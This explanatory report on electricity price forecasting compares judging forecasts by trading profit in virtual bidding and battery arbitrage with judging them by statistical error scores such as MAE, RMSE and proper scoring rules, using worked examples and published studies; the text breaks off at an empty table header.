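# Judging electricity price forecasts by trading profit rather than statistical error

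## How a price forecast becomes a bid

Electricity price forecasting means predicting wholesale power prices, usually for each hour of the next day. It became a research field in the early 1990s, when Britain and the Scandinavian countries opened their power sectors to competition. Most research still covers horizons of up to 48 hours (Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron, 2022, *Forecasting Electricity Prices*). Over these horizons, power behaves unlike other commodities because storage is expensive and supply has to match demand at every moment. A price can jump a hundredfold for an hour or fall below zero on a windy holiday.

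Forecasters have usually ranked their models by how far the predicted prices are from the actual ones. A trader, however, makes money by taking the right side of a price difference that is larger than the cost of trading. Some researchers therefore want to score forecasts by the profit they produce. Others defend the statistical scores, and a third group builds the trading decision into the training of the model.

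### Two prices for the same hour

Most organised US markets price each hour of electricity twice. On the day before delivery, power plants offer output for each hour, and the grid operator picks the cheapest combination that meets expected demand. The result is a financial commitment, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most of these markets. On the day of delivery, the operator adjusts the plan every few minutes, and the real-time market settles only the differences from the day-ahead quantities. Suppose a utility buys 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) day-ahead at $40 per MWh and then uses 104. It pays $40 per MWh for the first 100 and the real-time price for the other four. If it uses 97, it sells three back at the real-time price.

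Little energy is left for the real-time market. PJM, the grid operator for thirteen states and the District of Columbia, had a day-ahead load of 800,515 gigawatt-hours in 2025 and a real-time load of 810,894, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The net difference is about 1.3%.

Each auction has a single clearing price. In the example in FERC's *RTO in America*, a 600 MW plant offers power at $50 per MWh, a 300 MW plant at $100 and a 150 MW plant at $150. If demand is 825 MW, the operator needs the first two plants, and both receive $100, the offer of the more expensive one. At 975 MW the third plant must also run, and all three receive $150. A modest surprise in demand can therefore create a wide gap between the day-ahead and real-time prices. If the operator plans for 825 MW and a hot afternoon raises demand to 975 MW, the day-ahead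 price is $100 and the real-time price is $150.

The spread is the day-ahead price minus the real-time price for the same hour and place, so here it is −$50. A positive spread means power cost more in the day-ahead market. *Trading Electrons* (Hubert, Lolas and Sircar, 2026) uses the same sign and the traders' term, "DART spread". *Deep Learning-Based Electricity Price Forecast for Virtual Bidding in Wholesale Electricity Market* (Wang, Magableh and colleagues, 2024) subtracts in the opposite order, so its −$12 is a spread of +$12 in this report.

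Much of the spread comes from unexpected events, such as when a power plant fails, a transmission line reaches its limit, or the weather changes. Scarcity can raise a price much more than spare supply usually lowers it. PJM's average real-time price in 2025, weighted by consumption, was $50.73, while the median was $38.11 and the standard deviation was $58.74.

A forecast can earn money only if some of the difference between the day-ahead and real-time prices is predictable, and there are reasons for the two to differ on average. Hubert and colleagues point to a risk premium, which arises because generators and utilities dislike exposure to real-time prices and may pay to avoid it. Large buyers can also push the day-ahead price down by bidding for less than they expect to use. In the equilibrium model in *Virtual Trading in Multi-Settlement Electricity Markets* (Capponi, Iyengar and colleagues,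 2025), this underbidding holds the day-ahead price below the expected real-time price, which makes the expected spread negative. Speculators who buy day-ahead then narrow the gap, and in the limit of very many traders they close it.

A forecaster can predict only part of this spread in advance. *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025), which came out of a forecasting and trading competition, plots the British spread by hour of the day. The average differs from one hour to the next, and a forecaster can learn that pattern. But the spread at a given hour still varies a great deal from day to day, because the real-time price depends on system imbalances that are almost impossible to predict the day before.

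### One megawatt-hour through both settlements

A virtual bid is a purely financial position in the day-ahead market that reverses automatically at the real-time price, so the trader needs no power plant or customers. Virtual supply (an INC) means selling day-ahead and buying the same quantity back in real time. Virtual demand (a DEC) is the opposite trade.

In an example that New York's grid operator uses to teach settlement (Craan, 2024, *Virtual Trading Market Settlements*), a trader sells virtual supply in New York City for the hour starting at 9 a.m. The price at any location is the sum of its energy, transmission loss and congestion components. Day-ahead, these are $23.90, $3.08 and $2.29 per MWh, so the trader receives $29.27 for each MWh sold. In real time, they are $23.90, $2.34 and $2.91. The real-time figures cover a single five-minute interval; if they held for the whole hour,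 the trader would pay $29.15 to buy back each MWh.

The trader has made 12 cents. The operator's fee, which was 10.66 cents per cleared MWh in 2023, reduces that to just over one cent. A separate federal fee must also be deducted, along with any share of uplift, the charge that funds payments to generators whose market revenue does not cover their costs. The trader therefore earned almost nothing despite predicting the direction correctly. Someone who had taken the other side would have lost about 23 cents.

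In general, for a position of q MWh and a trading cost of c dollars per MWh:

- Virtual supply earns q × (spread − c).
- Virtual demand earns q × (−spread − c).

With a cost c of $5 per MWh and a spread of +$9, virtual supply earns $4 per MWh and virtual demand loses $14. If the spread is +$3, both lose money, and the trader would have done better to stay out. The trader therefore sells day-ahead if the predicted spread is above c, buys day-ahead if it is below −c, and otherwise does nothing.

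Wang and colleagues use $5 as the break-even point in the Texas market, nearly fifty times the New York fee of about ten cents. At the New York fee, almost any spread is worth trading if the forecaster can predict its direction, but at $5 the forecaster has to identify the hours with large spreads. In most hours the Texas model predicted a spread within the $5 band, which means no trade.

A trader who cares only about average profit needs to predict the expected spread, the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes, because profit changes linearly with the spread. The expected spread can differ a lot from the most likely one. If the spread will be +$6 with 90% probability and −$100 with 10%, a trader going by the most likely outcome would sell, but the expected spread is −$4.60, so selling would lose money on average.

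The trader also has to bid the day before delivery. Hubert and colleagues list day-ahead deadlines of 05:00 in New York, 10:00 in Texas and 10:30 in New England. A New York bid is therefore due 19 to 42 hours before the hours it covers. When bidding, the trader knows neither of the two prices and does not yet have all of the current day's spreads. Wang and colleagues fill in the missing spreads with zeros. The Texas test in *$t_0$* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose forecasting model, fixes every forecast at 09:00 on the day before delivery and uses only information available by then.

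The payoff formulas usually also assume that the trade has no price impact, meaning that it is too small to move the market price. A virtual seller can make sure its order clears by offering at the lowest permitted price, and a virtual buyer by bidding at the highest.

European markets follow a similar sequence under other names. The main auction closes around noon on the day before delivery and sets all 24 hourly prices together. An intraday market opens afterwards, and in countries such as Germany and Poland a balancing market prices the remaining deviations. A small wind farm there can face much the same choice as a virtual trader. Maciejowska and colleagues describe a rule in which the owner sells each hour's output day-ahead if the forecast day-ahead price is above the forecast intraday price, and otherwise waits for the intraday market. The gain from forecasting is the extra income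 compared with always selling day-ahead.

### A battery trades hours against each other

A battery owner makes money from the price difference between two hours of the same day. The owner forecasts the next day's prices, then uses the day-ahead auction to buy electricity in a cheap hour and sell it in a later, more expensive one. *From electricity prices to profits* (2026) models close to the simplest case, a 1 MWh battery that can fully charge or discharge within an hour. The battery counts as a consumer on the grid, so its owner pays distribution fees on all the electricity it buys.

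Charging and discharging also waste energy. Maciejowska and colleagues describe a strategy by Uniejewski and Weron in which each MWh bought leaves 0.8 MWh to sell. Before fees, the profit per MWh bought is then

profit = 0.8 × selling price − buying price.

Buying at €30 and selling at €90 earns €42, but buying at €80 and selling at €95 loses €4. When prices are positive, the selling price must be at least 25% above the buying price for the trade to break even.

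The trading rule compares every pair of hours in which the purchase comes before the sale and picks the pair with the highest predicted profit. These are often the cheapest and most expensive hours of the day, but not always, because a battery that charges at noon cannot sell at that morning's peak. The choice depends on how the forecast prices compare with one another, so adding €20 to all 24 would not change it.

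The owner still has to decide whether to trade at all. In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), a battery with a charging and discharging efficiency of 90% trades only when the predicted profit exceeds a preset threshold. Uniejewski and Weron use price limits instead. They take a range of likely prices for each hour, then bid to buy at the top of the range in the cheap hour and offer to sell at the bottom of the range in the expensive hour. If the market accepts only one of the two orders, the owner has to make up the difference by buying or selling energy in the balancing market.

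### Scoring the forecast and scoring the trade

An example with six hours of invented data is enough to define the usual measures. The trader follows the virtual bidding rule with 1 MWh per trade and a cost of $5.

| Hour | Predicted spread | Actual spread | Trade | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$8 | +$12 | Virtual supply | +$7 |
| 2 | +$2 | +$11 | None | $0 |
| 3 | −$7 | −$30 | Virtual demand | +$25 |
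| 4 | +$6 | −$4 | Virtual supply | −$9 |
| 5 | −$1 | +$1 | None | $0 |
| 6 | +$3 | +$7 | None | $0 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, whatever their direction:

MAE = sum of |actual − predicted| ÷ number of hours.

The misses here are 4, 9, 23, 10, 2 and 4 dollars, which gives an MAE of $8.67. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

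RMSE = √(sum of (actual − predicted)² ÷ number of hours).

It comes to $11.15. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, and hour 3 alone accounts for 71% of the squared error, although it is also the trader's best trade. Both measures apply to forecasts of a single price. For forecasts of a whole probability distribution, researchers use proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true distribution.

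Precision and recall apply to forecasts of events. Here the event is a spread above $5, which is when virtual supply makes a profit. The event was forecast for hours 1 and 4, and it happened in hours 1, 2 and 6.

Precision = correct predictions of the event ÷ all predictions of it = 1/2.

Recall = correct predictions of the event ÷ all times it happened = 1/3.

The trader lost $9 on the false alarm in hour 4. The two missed events caused no loss, but predicting them would have earned $8.

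Net profit is trading gains minus losses and all costs. The three trades made $12, made $30 and lost $4, and placing them cost $15, so the net profit was $23. Researchers compare this with perfect-foresight profit, the amount the same rule would have earned had it known the prices in advance. For these six hours that is $40, so the forecast captured a little over half of the available profit. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) uses the same benchmark, under the name "Oracle", for batteries in Germany, Poland and Spain.

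Perfect-foresight profit depends heavily on the trading rule, so results reported as a percentage of it are hard to compare between studies. Wang and colleagues allow 1 MWh of trading per day and divide it evenly among the hours the rule selects. Between January and October 2024, their rule earns $5,134 with perfect foresight over all hours but $14,957 with perfect foresight over a single evening hour, because the whole MWh then goes into the hour with the largest spreads.

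All these profits come from backtests. A backtest calculates what a trading rule would have earned on past prices, as the table does for six hours. The result means little if the model was trained on the days it predicts. A walk-forward test guards against this by retraining the model at intervals, each time on data from before the days it then predicts. Wang and colleagues first train on data from 1 January to 23 December 2023, use the following week to choose between versions of the model, and predict the first week of January 2024. They then move all three periods forward by seven days and repeat. They leave out 31 December because bids for 1 January are due that day, so a trader would have to train the model then, with complete data only up to the 30th.

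A weekly update is still less frequent than common practice in the industry, where forecasters often retrain their models every day. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues, 2020) recommends daily retraining. It also recommends testing over at least a year, because a few selected weeks can easily miss the rare conditions that move prices most. With daily retraining, a one-year test means estimating the model 365 times.

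## The case for judging a forecast by the bidder's profit

A virtual bidder uses a price forecast to make one choice for each hour: sell day-ahead, buy day-ahead or stay out. Two forecasts that lead to the same choices earn the same profit, even if one is far more accurate. A forecast can also be close to the actual spread but get its sign wrong, so the trader loses money. People who want to score forecasts by profit base their case on this mismatch between accuracy and profit.

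### Four hours, two forecasts

Suppose the actual spread alternates between +$6 and −$6 and trading costs $2 per MWh. Each hour, the trader sells 1 MWh day-ahead if the predicted spread is above +$2 and buys 1 MWh day-ahead if it is below −$2.

| Hour | Actual spread | Forecast A | Profit with A | Forecast B | Profit with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$6 | −$3 | −$8 | +$30 | +$4 |
| 2 | −$6 | +$3 | −$8 | −$30 | +$4 |
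| 3 | +$6 | −$3 | −$8 | +$30 | +$4 |
| 4 | −$6 | +$3 | −$8 | −$30 | +$4 |
| Total | | | −$32 | | +$16 |

Forecast A misses by $9 in every hour and forecast B by $24, so their MAEs are $9 and $24. Each forecast's RMSE equals its MAE because its misses are all the same size. A is the better forecast by either measure, but a bidder using A loses $32, while a bidder using B earns $16.

In hour 1, the trader needs only a prediction above $2. A prediction of $1 is $5 too low and keeps the trader out of a trade worth $4. A prediction of $506 is $500 too high, but the trader still earns the $4. In hour 2, where the spread is negative, only predictions that are too high can reduce the trader's profit. MAE and RMSE depend only on the size of each error, so an error that doesn't affect profit counts as much as one of the same size that does.

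A forecast that misses the actual $6 spread by less than $4 guarantees the right trade, because the predicted spread still exceeds the $2 cost of trading. But real-time prices are hard enough to predict that misses will often be larger, and the size of a larger miss doesn't determine whether the trade makes money.

A forecast of zero for every hour would have an MAE of $6, lower than A or B. It would also never trade.

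Dividing B's predictions by five would make them perfect, but it would not raise the trader's profit, because the trader already earns the full $16 possible with perfect foresight when using B.

### When the median and the mean have opposite signs

The four-hour example depends on numbers chosen to make the point. A more general argument concerns what a forecaster should predict when the spread is uncertain, and it applies even if the forecaster knows the exact probability of every outcome.

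Suppose the spread is +$3 in nine hours out of ten and −$60 in the tenth, and nobody can tell in advance which hour will be the bad one, so the forecaster has to give the same number for every hour. Raising that number by a dollar reduces the error by a dollar in every hour when the actual spread is higher, and increases it by a dollar in every hour when the spread is lower. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the MAE as long as more than half of the outcomes lie above it, and lowering it helps as long as more than half lie below. The forecast with the lowest MAE is the median, which here is +$3. It would still be +$3 if the spread in the bad hour were −$600, because the size of the rare loss doesn't affect the median.

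Expected profit does depend on the size of the loss, because it follows the mean spread. The mean here is (9 × 3 − 60) ÷ 10, or −$3.30. With a cost of $2, the two forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast for every hour | MAE | RMSE | Trade | Profit over ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$3.00 (the median) | $6.30 | $19.92 | Virtual supply | −$53 |
| −$3.30 (the mean) | $11.34 | $18.90 | Virtual demand | +$13 |

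The trader who follows the median makes $1 nine times and then loses $62, while the trader who follows the mean loses $5 nine times and then makes $58.

RMSE does not share this particular fault. For a constant forecast, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average squared error = variance of the spread + (forecast − mean spread)².

The forecaster cannot change the variance, and the other part of the expected squared error is zero when the forecast equals the mean. So a forecaster who minimises RMSE predicts the mean, which is the number a profit-seeking trader needs.

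Western Denmark has had spreads of this shape since March 2025, when a new method of activating reserve power changed how balancing prices behave. For the period after the change, Heiser, Kazempour and Pourahmadi (2026), in *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?*, report a median spread of about +€16.70 per MWh and a mean of about −€3.30. The day-ahead price was usually higher than the balancing price, but a few very high balancing prices pulled the average below zero. The constant forecast with the lowest MAE is +€16.70, and a trader who followed it would sell day-ahead in every hour. That trader would profit in most hours but lose an average of about €3.30 per MWh before costs. The constant forecast with the lowest RMSE is −€3.30, and a trader who followed it would buy day-ahead in every hour and gain that amount on average, before costs.

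The trader in this Danish study owns a wind farm, but the arithmetic is the same as for a virtual bid. If the farm sells a quantity day-ahead and settles the difference from its actual output at the balancing price, its revenue is

revenue = spread × quantity sold day-ahead + balancing price × actual output.

The bid does not affect the last term. Each extra MWh sold day-ahead therefore earns the spread, as virtual supply does, and each MWh held back earns minus the spread.

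No trader would use one number for a whole year, but the argument also applies to a forecast that changes from hour to hour. Each hour has its own distribution of possible spreads, and if that distribution is skewed, its median and mean can have opposite signs. The mean is harder to estimate than the median, however. In Denmark a few extreme prices determine its sign, so a trader working from a short history could easily get the sign wrong.

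Medians are also common in practice. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* uses the median of each predicted distribution as the point forecast and reports both its MAE and RMSE. Maciejowska and colleagues note that researchers often train neural networks by minimising absolute errors but usually fit regressions by minimising squared errors. A trader who trains a network on spreads by minimising absolute errors will therefore get estimates of the median spreads, whatever score the trader applies afterwards. Switching to squared errors would fix that, but for advocates of profit scoring RMSE is only a partial answer, because it still ranks A above B in the four-hour example.

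### Interest rates, weather and stock prices

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, examined why firms that care about profit buy professional economic forecasts when a naive model often does about as well by RMSE and MAE. Either the firms were wasting their money or the error measures did not capture the forecasts' value. Leitch and Tanner scored forecasts by profit and found only very weak relationships between the usual error measures and a forecast's value. They also concluded that, if this result is robust, least-squares regression may be the wrong tool for many studies of economic behaviour, because it fits a model by minimising squared errors.

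*Professional economic forecasts* (1995) judged forecasts by how often they predicted the right direction. In an interest-rate setting, this measure correlates strongly with profit.

A teaching example from the Economics Network, a British organisation that supports university economics teaching, shows how much measures of error and direction can disagree. One forecast has a mean squared error of 11.22 and another has 44,557.97, equivalent to RMSEs of about 3.3 and 211. Yet a statistical test gives evidence that the second forecast can predict direction, and no such evidence for the first. A user who needs only the direction should therefore choose the second forecast, despite its much larger errors.

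Meteorologists had developed a vocabulary for the distinction. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three ways in which a forecast can be good:

- Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster actually believes.
- Quality is the match between the forecast and what happens.
- Value is the benefit that people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

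MAE and RMSE measure a forecast's quality, and a trader's profit is one form of its value. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy as writing that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value by influencing users' decisions.

Murphy also explained why better quality may not bring more value. The relationship is nonlinear, and he warned that value may not even rise steadily with quality unless one accounts for quality's several aspects. The Danish spreads fit this description. Average distance from the outcome is one aspect of quality, and bias in the mean is another. A forecaster who switches from the mean to the median can reduce the average distance but introduce a bias that costs the trader money.

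In *Economic and statistical measures of forecast accuracy*, Granger and Pesaran (2000) argued that economists should tie how they evaluate a forecast more closely to the decision it serves. They observed that meteorologists had long used decision theory for this purpose, while textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it. Their main example is a problem with two possible states of the world and two possible actions.

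A virtual seller's choice fits this form if there are only two possible spreads, one at which selling gains G dollars and another at which it loses L. If p is the probability of the favourable spread, selling has a positive expected profit when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L ÷ (G + L).

In the ten-hour example, selling gains $1 or loses $62, so the probability of a favourable spread must exceed 62/63, or 98.4%, for selling to make sense. The probability is 90%, so the trader should not sell. The same probability forecast could justify a trade for someone facing smaller losses. An error in the forecast matters only if it moves the probability across the threshold, which depends on the payoffs.

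Granger and Pesaran also connected the Kuipers score, which comes from meteorology, to tests of market timing in finance. The score is the share of events the forecaster predicted minus the share of non-events for which they gave a false alarm. Someone who predicts a positive spread in all ten hours is right 90% of the time but scores zero, because both shares are 100%. Zero is a reasonable score for a forecast that never changes, but the Kuipers score still counts every event equally, whether it is worth $1 or $1,000.

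*On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* adapts a loss function from Granger, Pesaran and Skouras, and uses both the sign and the size of the actual movement. In the four-hour example, this kind of measure gives forecast B $6 an hour, or $24 in total, and forecast A −$24. Subtracting $8 in trading costs leaves $16 for B and −$32 for A, which are their actual profits. B's exaggerated predictions don't affect the result. The paper gives robustness to outlying forecasts as an advantage of this measure over traditional loss functions.

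A real trader does not know G and L in advance, because more than two spreads are possible. Heiser and colleagues therefore choose the thresholds by profit. Their classifier gives each hour a score between 0 and 1, and higher scores mean stronger evidence of a positive spread. The wind farm sells more than its expected output if the score is above an upper threshold, sells less if it is below a lower one, and otherwise bids its expected output. They try four values for each threshold and keep the pair with the best financial result on a month of data held back from training. The thresholds need not be symmetric, so the farm can require stronger evidence before taking the side with the larger possible losses.

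They choose between versions of the classifier using a statistical score rather than profit. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive-spread hour above a random negative-spread one. They can also drop from training the hours with the smallest spreads, where the profit hardly depends on the bid and a tiny price change could reverse the correct answer.

### The same error costs different users different amounts

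Electricity researchers approached the question from the perspective of power users and power plants. When Zareipour, Canizares and Bhattacharya (2010) published *Economic Impact of Electricity Market Price Forecasting Errors*, they knew of no earlier study of what inaccurate price forecasts cost the people who rely on them. They studied two industrial consumers: a process plant with its own generators and a municipal water plant that could move some of its pumping to cheaper hours. For each, they worked out the best operating schedule for the next day assuming the forecast prices were correct, then compared its cost with that of a schedule based on the actual prices.

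Zareipour's thesis, *Price Forecasting and Optimal Operation of Wholesale Customers*, introduced an index for this comparison:

forecast inaccuracy economic impact = (cost with the forecast − cost with perfect foresight) ÷ cost with the forecast.

The index is the share of the bill due to forecasting errors. If a plant spends $105,000 using the forecast and would have spent $100,000 with perfect foresight, the index is 4.8%.

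According to Maciejowska and colleagues' review, Zareipour and colleagues estimated that a one per cent improvement in the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) would reduce costs by about 0.1% to 0.35%, but still concluded that MAPE was not a good measure. MAPE divides each miss by the actual price, so a small miss can produce a very large percentage error when the price is close to zero. If the price is $2 and the forecast was $10, the error is 400%, although the miss is only $8.

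Profit depends on the user as well as on the forecast. Maciejowska and colleagues describe simulations by Delarue and colleagues of power plants scheduled using price forecasts. With a poor forecast, a gas plant's profit could easily fall 20% below what it would earn with perfect foresight, while a coal plant rarely lost more than 10%. Forecasts that were too low usually caused much larger losses than forecasts that were too high. A forecast's MAE is the same whichever plant uses it, and whether it is too high or too low by a given amount.

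Batteries are an even clearer case. Suppose actual prices over four periods are €50, €30, €60 and €90. A forecast that is €25 too high in every period has an MAE of €25, but it still leads the battery's owner to buy at €30 and sell at €90, the best available trade. A flat forecast of €55 has an MAE of only €17.50 but gives the owner no reason to trade. Cai, Mae and Matsuhashi (2024) show that, for consumers who shift their demand in response to prices, a forecast with a good mean squared error is not necessarily the more profitable one. They propose a criterion that emphasises the timing of price peaks and dips.

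A profit score also gives a forecast's value in dollars, which a power producer can compare with the forecast's price when deciding whether to buy a better one. A $1 reduction in MAE does not show whether the extra income will exceed that price. Kalczynski and Zerom (2015), in *Price forecast valuation for the NYISO electricity market*, designed a method for this decision. They simulated a thermal power plant in New York with several price forecasts and with perfect information, then ranked the forecasts by the plant's operating profit over a long period. They also found that an improvement in statistical accuracy did not guarantee a higher profit.

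By 2022, Maciejowska and colleagues counted economic evaluation among the three main trends in electricity price forecasting, but reported that the field had no standard procedure for it and that nearly every study used a different set-up. More recent papers often report both statistical and economic results. Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski (2023), in *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach*, evaluated their forecasts by statistical criteria and in battery trading, and concluded that the statistical criteria were not enough. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* reaches a similar conclusion after finding no apparent correlation between lower errors and higher profit per trade in its German data.

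*Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) adds that the best decision depends on whether the manager wants more profit or less risk. This slightly complicates the case for scoring forecasts by profit. Total profit is the right score for a trader who cares only about the average result, but a trader who could not survive a run of large losses needs a score that also reflects risk. Both scores must still be based on the trader's results.

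### A virtual bidder's test in Texas

Researchers on virtual bidding had already begun to adapt their scores to the bidder when the Texas study appeared. *Machine Learning-Driven Virtual Bidding with Electricity Market Efficiency Analysis* (2021) uses RMSE and the share of predictions with the correct sign, since the sign determines which side the trader should take. It calculates both on the largest 1% of spreads, positive or negative, because the most money is at stake in those hours. That is about 88 hours in a full year of hourly prices, so a model could do badly in the other 8,672 and still get an excellent score.

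Wang and colleagues go further and evaluate their forecasts by running trading strategies on them. They study the market run by ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, where they considered virtual bidding underexplored. They forecast the spread in the "system lambda", the system-wide price of energy before local congestion is added. Their model is a Transformer, a neural network that learns how strongly parts of its input relate to one another. Its inputs include forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power.

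The model assigns each hour to one of five ranges of the spread rather than predicting the spread in dollars. The trader uses the range to decide whether to sell, buy or stay out. This suits a virtual bidder, who would stay out at a predicted spread of either $1 or $2 when the trade costs $5.

The test covers the 42 weeks from 1 January to 20 October 2024, with weekly retraining, an uplift cost of $5 per MWh and a limit of 1 MWh a day. Wang and colleagues compare seven versions of the model, labelled A to G, and seven trading strategies, T1 to T7. For each model they report classification scores alongside profit. Besides precision, these include the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

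F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A model that predicts a large spread only once and gets it right has perfect precision, but its F1 score will be poor if it missed fifty others.

| | Result in the Texas test |
|---|---|
| Best precision and F1 | Model C, which earned little |
| Highest profit | Model G, with $2,482 from trading hour 19 |
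| Perfect foresight in the same hour | $14,957 |

Someone choosing by precision or F1 would have picked model C and missed most of the profit that model G made. But precision and F1 are classification scores. Wang and colleagues do not compare profit with MAE, and a model that predicts ranges has no natural MAE. Their results support the argument that a bidder should look at profit, but they do not directly show whether a lower MAE would have identified the best model.

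F1 and profit disagree because precision and recall count hours, so a correct prediction that earns $1 improves them as much as one that earns $500. A model can get a high F1 score by correctly predicting many hours that earn little, yet miss the few evenings when the spread is very large.

Model G's profit of $2,482 is about $8.44 per day of the test, or 17% of what perfect foresight would have earned in hour 19. Wang and colleagues chose the best strategy and hour by comparing backtested profits, so the figure is more flattering than a result from a strategy fixed in advance. Even so, a trader can compare $8.44 a day on a single MWh with the cost of running the model, which isn't possible with an F1 score.

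## The case for keeping statistical scores

Defenders of statistical scores distrust backtested profit because it depends on the rule that turns the forecast into bids as well as on the forecast itself. A badly designed rule can earn more from a false forecast than from a true one, and even a sensible rule ignores most of the information in a forecast. They prefer a score that rewards the forecaster for reporting the true probabilities and does not depend on who trades on the forecast.

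### Scores that reward an honest forecast

A scoring rule penalises a forecaster based on the probabilities they reported and what then happened. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution P minimises the expected penalty by reporting P. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, some dishonest reports may do as well on average as the honest one.

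Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of a positive spread at 7 p.m. tomorrow. The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the spread is positive and 0 if it isn't. The expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

This is lowest at q = 0.7 and nowhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the expected penalty would be

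0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q,

which keeps falling until q reaches 1. The forecaster would then do best by claiming to be certain.

Researchers often score forecasts of the whole price distribution with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). As *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains, the CRPS is the Brier score for the event "the price will be below x", added up over every possible x.

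### What the forecaster has to be told

Many users want a single number instead of a distribution. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how badly a score can mislead when it is used to judge single-number forecasts. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. The statistician knew the process that generated the values and predicted the true mean each day. The optimist always predicted 5, and the pessimist always predicted 0.05.

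| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error because the statistician reported the mean, while the median minimizes expected absolute error. A statistician who knows in advance that forecasts will be scored on absolute error reports the median instead and scores 0.86.

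Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a forecast should either disclose the score beforehand, or name the summary of the distribution they want, such as the mean, and use a score that matches it. This counters part of the case for judging forecasts by profit, because a trader in Denmark could avoid the losses from following the median by asking for the mean.

Gneiting also proves that weighting the errors by the outcome changes which forecast is best. This is a problem for the 2021 virtual bidding study that calculated RMSE on only the largest 1% of spreads. Suppose the spread is +$3 in 99 hours out of 100 and −$200 in the other, and nobody can predict which hour that is. The mean is +$0.97, so a bidder with very low costs should sell day-ahead. But if only the largest spread counts, the best forecast for every hour is −$200. A bidder who followed that forecast would buy day-ahead every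 hour and lose $97 over the 100 hours, before costs.

Lago and colleagues defend MAE by arguing that profits and costs in most electricity trading depend linearly on prices and forecasting errors, so a linear measure represents the user's risk better than a squared one. This holds when the quantity is fixed. If a factory will use 100 MWh tomorrow whatever the price, a €5/MWh forecast error makes its budget wrong by €500, and a €10/MWh error by €1,000. RMSE squares errors, so the second would count four times as much as the first.

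The argument doesn't hold for a virtual bidder, because the forecast determines the bidder's position. The bidder's loss jumps when the forecast is wrong enough to change the trade, instead of growing steadily with the error.

### How overstating uncertainty can raise profit

*Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) contains the most detailed criticism of profit scores in electricity forecasting. Hirsch works for the trading arm of the power company Statkraft, so he has reason to care about profit.

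They first criticize Uniejewski and Weron's battery strategy, which sets its price limits at the ends of a range of likely prices. They list seven studies that use it. One of these, by Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski on the hybrid Factor-QRA approach, had concluded that statistical criteria were not enough.

The trader sets the width of the range by picking a level α. The buying limit is the (1 − α) quantile of the price in the cheap hour, and the selling limit is the α quantile in the expensive hour. With α = 25%, the trader will pay up to a price that the forecaster considers 75% likely to be high enough for the order to be accepted. Hirsch and Ziel simplify the strategy by assuming that the market accepts both orders or neither.

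The expected profit is then

probability of acceptance × average profit on accepted trades.

A forecaster who overstates the uncertainty raises the buying limit and lowers the selling limit. The market accepts more trades, but the extra trades are less profitable on average, so total profit can rise or fall.

In the simulation, prices follow normal distributions with means of €50 and €100 and a standard deviation of €10, and overstating the uncertainty increases profit by the amount given in the formula. The table below assumes α = 25%, independent prices and a 1 MWh battery with no energy losses.

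| | Honest forecast | Forecast with doubled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Buying limit | €56.74 | €63.49 |
| Selling limit | €93.26 | €86.51 |
| Probability of acceptance | 56% | 83% |
| Average profit if accepted | €58.47 | €53.52 |
| Expected profit | €32.89 | €44.45 |

The false forecast earns 35% more because it overstates the uncertainty, which loosens limits that the trader should not have set. The two prices are so far apart that almost any trade makes money, but limits based on the honest forecast stop the trader from paying €60 for power that will probably sell for about €100. With no limits, the expected profit would be €50.

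If the means are €90 and €100 and the standard deviation is €20, stating it as €40 lowers expected profit from €15.16 to €14.16, because the wider limits let in more losing trades. The reward for exaggerating the standard deviation therefore depends on the day's prices, and no fixed correction would remove it.

The strategy also handles correlation badly. The market accepts both orders only if the price is low enough in the buying hour and high enough in the selling hour, which happens less often when the two prices rise and fall together. If prices are normally distributed and each limit is set at the median for its hour, the probability that both orders are accepted is 25% when the prices are independent but about 10% when their correlation is 0.8. Hirsch and Ziel found that profits in their simulation also fell as correlation rose. Yet correlation should make battery trading safer, because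 a high price in the buying hour tends to come with a high price in the selling hour.

### Many forecasts, one battery schedule

Hirsch and Ziel's second criticism also applies to well-designed trading rules. A battery's schedule depends on only a few features of the forecast, so very different forecasts can produce the same schedule and profit.

Two hypothetical batteries can each buy 1 MWh a day, again with no energy losses. The one-hour battery can charge fully in an hour. The two-hour battery has half the power, so it can buy or sell only 0.5 MWh in any hour.

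| Hour | True expected price | Wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
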